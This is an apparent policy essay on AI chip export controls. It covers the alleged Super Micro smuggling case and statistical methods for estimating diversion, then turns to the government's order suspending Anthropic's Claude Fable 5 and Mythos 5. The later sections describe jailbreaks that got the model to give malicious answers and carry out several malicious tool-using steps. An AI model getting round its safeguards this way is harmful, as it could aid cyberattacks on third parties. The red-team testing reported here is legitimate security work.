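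Prosecutors say the defendants also set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones, and used some of the replicas for a company audit in August 2025. According to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, one auditor never inspected the replicas in person. The auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas.

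Before the Commerce Department came to make a post-shipment verification in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers.

### What the inspection could establish

An officer who counted the boxes and compared their serial numbers with the invoice could have found that everything matched. This method works for milling machines because few people would build a convincing copy of one. But server cases look much alike, and their serial number stickers can be removed with warm air, so a match would have shown only that objects at the right address carried the right numbers.

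The officer could have learned more by choosing a few boxes at random, turning on the servers inside and reading the identification numbers stored in their chips. A replica would fail that test immediately. It was also suspicious that the servers were in storage, because a company that buys hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers normally wants to run them. The officer could have asked to see the data center and its electricity bills. But even finding real servers running in the declared building would not have shown the officer what their users were computing.

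The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but its announcement does not give the rating that Commerce assigned, so the case does not prove that the officers were fooled. The inspection took place about seven months after the shipments of April and May 2025, too late to stop them.

It is also unclear how investigators first learned of the scheme. The Justice Department credits the FBI, the Bureau of Industry and Security and its own counterintelligence section, but does not say what made them suspicious. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, Super Micro's board had examined 11 export transactions in 2024 and seen no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the rules. The review covered only transactions that the company's former auditor had questioned, so it may not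 have included any sales to the Southeast Asian buyer.

Liaw and Sun first pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a trial for 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty and that Liaw still denies the charges. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice. The court postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

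### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want AI chips to report their location so that officials don't have to rely on a sticker. In the strictest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Only that chip can produce the signature, so a replica or another chip cannot answer in its place.

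The server then measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the message has to go out and back, a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. For example, if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

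A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can also delay a reply from a chip that has not been moved. Officials would therefore need servers fairly close to the data centers they wanted to check. The method would also fail if someone extracted the secret key from the chip and put it on a device in Singapore.

A chip may not reply because it is in China with no connection to the outside, in a secure data center that its owner keeps off the internet, or in a box waiting for installation. The Southeast Asian company could have said that its servers weren't replying because they were still in storage. To catch a scheme like the one alleged, officials would have to treat a long period without replies as a reason to visit, and then switch on some of the servers.

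Location verification proves where a chip is but not how it is used, and a customer in China could rent the chip over the internet without moving it. If the system worked perfectly, it would confirm where AI chips are, roughly as Golden Sentry's annual inventories do for missiles, but with less travel for inspectors.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in late March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the approved version would not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. Some existing business practices could satisfy it, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. The House committee on China described the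 bill as stricter, saying it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill would instead require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips and let Commerce decide which kinds qualify. These could include location signals, inspections or statements from companies. Commerce would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products.

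Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman wants the visits to be random or at very short notice. The allegations in the Super Micro case support this criticism, since the hair dryer would have been little use if the inspector had arrived without warning. Surprise visits abroad would still need consent, though, and a host government may insist on notice.

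Chip companies have criticized the bill from the other side. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

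The security technology companies GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. They acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location technology. The chip industry fears losing exports, so neither side is a neutral judge of whether the system would work. An independent trial, in which testers moved some chips and tried to fake their location, would be better evidence than either side's letters.

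In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering the bill and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defense act. Rehman expected the act's final text in December.

In December 2025, Nvidia described monitoring software that data center operators can choose to install and that can show where their chips are running. An honest operator could use it to reassure Nvidia or a government, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia also argues that diverted servers have a short useful life because it gives them no support or software updates, according to Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. That may lower the servers' value, but if prosecutors are right, buyers in China were still willing to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth.

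Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Thousands of replicas are hard to build, move and label in secret, so many people may know about a scheme that an inspector cannot detect. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it then went to the House.

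## How much diversion the results of checks can reveal

If the replica servers fooled the inspector in December 2025, as prosecutors say the defendants intended, Commerce recorded a favorable check and learned nothing about the missing machines. Its published totals can't show how often inspectors are fooled. They also don't show how often checks detected diversion, because the ratings don't separate diversion from other problems.

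According to the Inspector General's figures for Russia and Belarus, officers made 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rated 38 of them unfavorable. Officers therefore reported signs of diversion in at most about one check in 18. The share of exports that buyers divert, called the prevalence, could be much lower or much higher.

### Why the unfavorable rate is not the diversion rate

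BIS specialists choose cases that look risky, so their checks can't show how common smugglers are among exporters' customers, just as a clinic that tests only people with a bad cough can't show how common tuberculosis is in a city. If the specialists choose well, diversion is more common among the exports they check than among exports in general. This selection bias can also make diversion look rarer than it is. Specialists work from shipping and licensing records, so they may miss a smuggler whose paperwork looks ordinary, and a route that nobody has thought of gets no checks.

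An unfavorable rating can also reflect problems other than diversion, such as forbidden use of a machine that never left its declared address or, in the State Department's Blue Lantern program, a company's refusal to cooperate.

When a check can't verify where goods are, it leaves open whether they were diverted, sometimes for years. Estimates of diversion can then vary widely, as they did for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that the company reportedly imported at least 136,000 of the chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited it at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. If the other 50,000 had gone to China, Megaspeed would have diverted 37 percent of its purchases. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially"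 all of the chips, which would put the figure near zero. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). BIS agents had made their own visit with Singapore police in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The departments said they do not usually comment on open investigations, and they announced no charges against the company. Malaysian officials had also visited data centers where Megaspeed's local affiliate was a tenant. *MITI*, from the technology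 site Lowyat.NET, quotes Malaysia's trade ministry as saying that these visits "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared."

Favorable ratings can also be wrong without anyone building a replica. The buyer may sell the machine a month after the visit, or the officer may have visited only a freight forwarder. GAO describes a favorable finding as one in which officials consider the party they checked a reliable recipient of American goods. That judgment is about the company and gives little information about where a particular machine is today.

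Finally, the totals count a visit to a laboratory that bought one oscilloscope the same as a visit to a company that bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. If 99 small buyers are honest and the one large buyer is a smuggler, the diversion rate is 1 percent by number of buyers but could be over 90 percent by value.

### Three figures from the same checks

Dividing the 38 unfavorable checks by all 676 gives the simplest rate, 5.6 percent. This treats every unverified case as honest, including the company in Hong Kong that had no premises there.

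Leaving out the 94 unverified checks gives 38 of 582, or 6.5 percent. That would be the better figure if officers failed to complete checks for reasons unrelated to diversion, such as illness or a slow ministry. It is too low if smugglers are harder to visit than honest firms, which seems likely because a front company often has no office.

Counting every unverified case as diversion gives 132 of 676 cases, or 19.5 percent. This is almost certainly too high for these cases, because most of the Chinese companies that BIS could not check in 2022 came off the Unverified List once officers gained access.

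The unverified cases account for the gap between 5.6 and 19.5 percent, but the true rate of diversion could fall outside that range, even among the exports that officers checked. If all 38 unfavorable ratings were for other violations, the checks would have found no diversion. If many of the 544 favorable ratings were wrong, the true rate could exceed 19.5 percent.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

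Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and alarm some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction:

*prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For export checks, the observed rate is the share of checks that BIS rates unfavorable. Sensitivity is the share of diverted exports that would get an unfavorable rating if checked, and specificity is the share of undiverted exports that would not. With a specificity of 98 percent, 2 in every 100 undiverted exports would still get an unfavorable rating if checked, by mistake or because the buyer had broken some other rule.

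The formula comes from adding up the two ways a check can turn out unfavorable. Suppose that buyers diverted 75 of every 1,000 exports of the kind that BIS checks, and that sensitivity is 50 percent and specificity 98 percent. Officers would catch about 37 of the 75 and give unfavorable ratings to 2 percent of the other 925, or about 19. The total is 56 in 1,000, the 5.6 percent that BIS observed. The formula reverses this calculation, going from 5.6 percent observed to about 7.5 percent diverted. A third of the unfavorable ratings would then be for exports that were not diverted.

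Those two assumptions are guesses, and the estimated prevalence depends heavily on them. The table shows the prevalence that would produce an observed rate of 5.6 percent under other assumptions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 45.3% | 12.4% |

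The 38 unfavorable checks could mean that buyers diverted fewer than 1 in 100 of the exports in question or more than half of them, depending on the sensitivity and specificity assumed for the checks. The Inspector General and GAO measured neither, so their reports give no reason to prefer one row or column to another.

It isn't clear whether 5.6 percent overstates or understates the true rate of diversion. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, in a guide to its software for this kind of estimate, explains that the observed rate is too high when specificity is below a certain level, because false alarms outnumber missed cases, and too low when specificity is above it. With an observed rate of 5.6 percent and a sensitivity of 50 percent, the two errors cancel at a specificity of about 97 percent, or about three false alarms in every 100 honest exports. A change of one false alarm per 100 would be enough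 to make 5.6 percent too high or too low.

The results can rule out some assumptions about specificity. If specificity were 94 percent, honest buyers alone would produce more unfavorable ratings than BIS recorded, and the formula would give a negative prevalence. The veterinary consultancy Ausvet warns in the notes to its online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, that a negative prevalence means the assumed values do not fit the data. When there are few checks, however, a negative prevalence can arise by chance. In fiscal 2022 only 2 of the 174 checks, or 1.1 percent, were unfavorable, which gives a negative prevalence at a specificity of 98 percent. But at that specificity, 174 checks would produce two or fewer false alarms about one time in three even with no diversion.

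The formula also doesn't account for checks that nobody completed. Dropping the unverified cases raises the observed rate to 6.5 percent and, assuming 50 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, raises the corrected rate from 7.5 to 9.4 percent. Either estimate applies only to the kind of export that BIS checked. A prevalence of 7.5 percent among shipments that specialists found suspicious could not be used to estimate the chance that the milling machine in Penang was diverted if no specialist had ever looked at it.

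BIS could narrow the range by listing every diversion that investigators later proved, checking its files for whether an officer had visited the buyer after the goods shipped, and counting how many of those visits ended in a favorable rating. This would probably overstate sensitivity, because schemes good enough to fool officers may also escape investigators. A harder test would be to send a second team, with more time and better equipment, to a sample of sites that had just passed. Both would need better records than the auditors found.

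### The chance of finding at least one case

A related calculation shows what a run of clean checks is worth. If officers pick exports at random, *p* is the prevalence and *s* is the sensitivity, each check has a probability of *ps* of finding a diversion. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is:

*1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ*

Suppose that buyers divert 1 percent of exports and that officers recognize half of the diversions they visit. Each check then has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a diversion. The chance that 100 checks find none is 0.995^100, or 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. Officers would need to make about 600 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

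A clean record is therefore weaker evidence against diversion than it seems. By 1999, Commerce had rated all 104 of its checks on exported computers favorable. It had not chosen those computers at random. Even if it had, and officers recognized half the diversions, a diversion rate of 5.7 percent would have produced a clean record about one time in 20.

Doubling the share of diversions that officers recognize would help BIS as much as doubling the number of visits. If smugglers learn to stage their sites and officers recognize only a tenth of diversions, 100 checks have less than a 10 percent chance of finding one. Teaching officers to switch on a server and read the number stored in its chips would probably cost less than hiring another dozen officers.

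### Evidence from outside the checks

Sometimes an item turns up where it should not be. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data center, to a Malaysian customer about a year earlier. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit and signed agreements against resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte identified the buyer from the serial numbers.

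Investigators who take apart Russian missiles and drones work with the same kind of evidence. A microchip in a wrecked drone proves that Russia got hold of it, but the chip may have left the factory before 2022, at a time when the sale could have been legal. Investigators also can't calculate a diversion rate from the wreckage, because it doesn't show how many chips of the same type went where the seller said they would.

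Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved AI chips to China with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's, so a low rate of diversion among all exports could still supply much of what a restricted buyer needs.

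Half of the estimate starts from allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It guesses that the authorities and journalists detect about 25 percent of smuggling, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and fewer than 190,000 at 80 percent.

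Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Neither has come to trial, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The other half of the estimate starts from the Chinese black market. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers, which it puts at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives a middle figure of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations.

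The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are very wide and some of the same cases appear in both. Other estimates add limited support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk later built on that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch took much of its method for the black market from CNAS, so the three estimates are far from independent.

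New allegations have come out since Epoch published its figures in April 2026. Prosecutors arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer on charges of helping to ship servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, cites press reports that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips, an unknown number of which may be Megaspeed's. If these allegations are true, either investigators have detected a larger share of the smuggling than Epoch assumed, or there was more smuggling than it estimated.

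Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the servers from their own customs, because selling them in China is legal. But such figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as the chemical declarations show. For example, Chinese customs may count servers built in Malaysia as imports from Malaysia even if they arrived through a third country's port.

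C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for individual shipments. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The gap in the Malaysian statistics is more than 200 times that amount. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

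Nvidia considers all of this a distraction. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The company, which has an interest in a low number, did not say what total the percentage is based on. The figure leaves out smuggling that never reached a court. If only a quarter of smuggling reached one, half a percent would become 2 percent, not far from Epoch's 3 percent. The two sides disagree mainly about how many cases remain unknown.

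### Adding a random sample

BIS could learn more about how common diversion is by choosing some of its checks at random. It would then know how often officers find problems at buyers it did not pick for looking suspicious.

Checking a random sample of buyers would also test whether the specialists choose well. In its own defense, BIS cites a rate of almost 20 percent unfavorable or unverified checks. That rate would be impressive if only 2 percent of randomly chosen buyers gave the same results. If 20 percent of them did, because small trading companies often move offices and ignore letters from embassies, the specialists would be doing no better than chance. BIS can't tell which is true without a random sample.

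A random sample would also help BIS estimate how many checks it needs, as the Inspector General requested. If officers recognize half of all diversions, BIS needs about 60 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case when buyers divert 10 percent of exports, and about 600 when they divert 1 percent. BIS would therefore have to know roughly how common diversion is before it could give a sensible number.

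One objection to random checks is that they waste visits. Suppose BIS makes 500 checks a year in a group of countries where 1 percent of buyers divert controlled goods, and that 10 percent of the buyers its specialists pick are diverters. If officers recognize half of the diversions, 500 targeted checks would find 25, while 500 random checks would find two or three. With 12 officers for the whole world, BIS can reasonably argue that they should spend their visits catching smugglers rather than compiling statistics.

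BIS would lose far fewer detections if it kept most of its checks targeted. Moving 50 of the 500 to a random sample would mean about two fewer detections a year. Those 50 checks would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one case if buyers were diverting 10 percent of all exports to those countries, but only a 22 percent chance if they were diverting 1 percent. A sample of that size could show that diversion was not rampant, but it could not measure a low rate.

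BIS lacks the resources to measure a low rate of diversion. If it chose all 1,840 of its annual checks at random and buyers diverted 1 percent of exports, officers would find about nine cases, and chance alone could easily make that four or 17. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If officers wrongly rated 2 percent of legitimate exports unfavorable, there would be about 36 false alarms, and investigators would have to follow up every unfavorable rating to identify the nine real cases.

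BIS could learn more from fewer visits by sampling a narrower group, such as buyers of AI servers in Southeast Asia, and by giving larger purchases a higher chance of selection. Two cases make up most of the alleged chip smuggling, so a sample that gave every shipment an equal chance of selection would probably miss the ones that mattered.

The effect on deterrence is harder to judge. Supporters of targeting can argue that a smuggler fears a visit more when officers concentrate on companies like his. But a smuggler who knows the warning signs can avoid them, by setting up a company with a plausible history or splitting an order among several buyers. Random checks would still leave him some risk, though at present a tiny one. If BIS spread 184 random checks, a tenth of its yearly total, over the roughly 30,500 license applications it handles, each application would have a 0.6 percent chance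 of a visit.

The unfavorable rate also cannot show whether checks deter smugglers. The rate would fall if smugglers stayed away for fear of inspection, but it would also fall if they got better at deceiving inspectors. BIS treats a high rate as proof that its checks work, even though a program that deterred every smuggler would find no diversion.

Random selection removes only the bias from choosing risky cases. Officers would still need consent to enter, and a sample stops being random when some of those selected refuse. If 14 percent of the random checks were unverified, as in the Russia and Belarus cases, BIS would again have to decide whether to count them as honest, count them as diversion or leave them out. With two weeks' notice, an owner could also stage a site that would pass a random check as easily as a targeted one.

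## Whether using an AI model from abroad counts as an export

All the estimates of diversion concern goods that left the United States, but a hosted AI model stays on its server when someone abroad uses it. Suppose an engineer at the pump factory in Penang asks a model on a server in Virginia to check a calculation. Only her question and the answer cross the border. Unless that exchange counts as an export, the Commerce Department has no clear ground to require a license for it, and nobody has to declare an end use.

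### American law before 2026

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Commerce's regulations do not generally cover remote use that involves no export of a controlled item, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been trying since 2009 to clarify how its rules apply to the internet (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It advised that renting out computing power was outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and calls it widely cited.

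A company can also make an export without sending anything across a border. If a manufacturer in Ohio gives controlled drawings to a Brazilian engineer on its staff, American law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to the foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, describes how BIS limited the meaning of "release" in a 2016 rule. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

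The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The Ohio manufacturer can therefore let its Brazilian engineer run a controlled program at work, but it may need a license to show him the source code, the version that programmers write and read.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the parameters, or weights, of certain AI models to the control list as entry 4E091. Open-weight models were exempt. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally delete the entry until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. The entry was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce acted against two AI models in June 2026. Even if enforced, it would have controlled the weights on the provider's servers, not the answers that customers receive.

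### The bill on remote access

Members of Congress have been trying to cover remote use since at least September 2024. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the current bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may regulate through licenses and penalties. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item under American jurisdiction from a different location. The commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

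In the House debate, supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the definition applies to any controlled item, so it would probably cover a hosted AI model if Commerce decided to control one. It also doesn't require the user to be abroad, so a Brazilian in Chicago who uses a model in Virginia would seem to fit it as well as the engineer in Penang does.

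Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the narrower Senate version in December 2025 to cover controlled technology reached through cloud infrastructure. IAPS argues in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for its main purpose of controlling rented chips. The bill would therefore be a weak basis for controlling a chatbot.

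The Senate had not passed either version by 17 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If it does not act before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation. Some of its provisions could still become law through the annual defense act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers want to attach several chip bills to that act, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

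### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026 and gave a smaller group Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

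The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS had also used to stop sales of particular chips. It required a license before any foreign national, meaning anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, could have access to either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

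Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Users in allied countries also lost access. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had been cut off overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

### The case for the order and the case against it

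Commerce explained little in the letter, so the government's case is known mostly from officials' public statements and press reports. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

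David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said that the researchers' jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He described the export order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who gave Axios a similar sequence of events.

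There was separate evidence that the safeguards could fail. Xander Davies, who leads a testing team at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team needed only a few hours to make Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team's method sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps using software tools. It isn't clear whether this finding influenced Commerce.

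In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic accepted that someone had found a jailbreak but disputed that it mattered. The method, it said, was to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models on this standard would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring.

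The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts. A method that finds a few known bugs is not itself a weapon, but officials could reasonably worry about what else it would make possible, and a small demonstration can't settle that. A defender's questions also look the same as an attacker's, because both begin by looking for the flaw. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". This supports Anthropic's view of the test but doesn't establish how attackers might use the same answers.

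Other circumstances made the order look less like a neutral safety decision. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. About ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. These facts are relevant to the government's motives and consistency, but it could still have been right about the jailbreak.

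### Whether a reply is a release

Commerce's legal case was strongest on access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. The weights are the technology itself, so letting a foreign researcher work with them directly is probably a release. Rozenshtein points out that restricting this access might exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

The argument is much harder to make for customers. Commerce's letter covered both sending the model out of the United States and releasing it to foreign nationals. A customer in Toronto receives text from a model that remains on an American server, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has sent the model to Canada. A Canadian customer in Boston never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Under BIS's 2016 explanation, she would seem to have at most potential access to the technology, which is not a release.

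Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's replies to a huge number of questions. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model does, giving access to the model begins to resemble transferring it. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

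The Harvard Law Review essay replies by pointing to how the regulations treat object code. An engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make running a program a release, the possibility of distillation should not make asking a model a question a release.

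The comparison is limited because a company that sends a controlled program abroad is exporting it even if it sends only object code, but Anthropic sent no program. Distillation also depends on volume, so a rule aimed at it would restrict customers who submit very large numbers of questions, whereas Commerce required a license for a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

Another theory, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, treats the model's replies as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the reply could be controlled technology. The user would certainly have received it, so this theory avoids the problem of what counts as a release. But Commerce put its license requirement on the two models, not on particular replies, and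 did not say which controlled items the replies might help someone make. Most replies contain no controlled technology. Banning all of them because some might contain it would require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute.

Section 744.22, the regulation that Commerce cited, also fits poorly. It concerns military intelligence uses and users connected with a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to every foreign national, including people in countries such as Canada who are hard to connect with those uses or users. Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision does not obviously exclude Canada, but it still applies only if there is an export.

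Anthropic could have cited section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software, as a defense. That defense may not fit much better than Commerce's theory, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none received a copy.

The Treasury Department's sanctions powers already extend to some cloud services for Russia. But those powers come from a different statute, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers fall in that category. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written once the text was available, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

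### The lawsuit and the end of the controls

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, challenged the order in federal court in Washington. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

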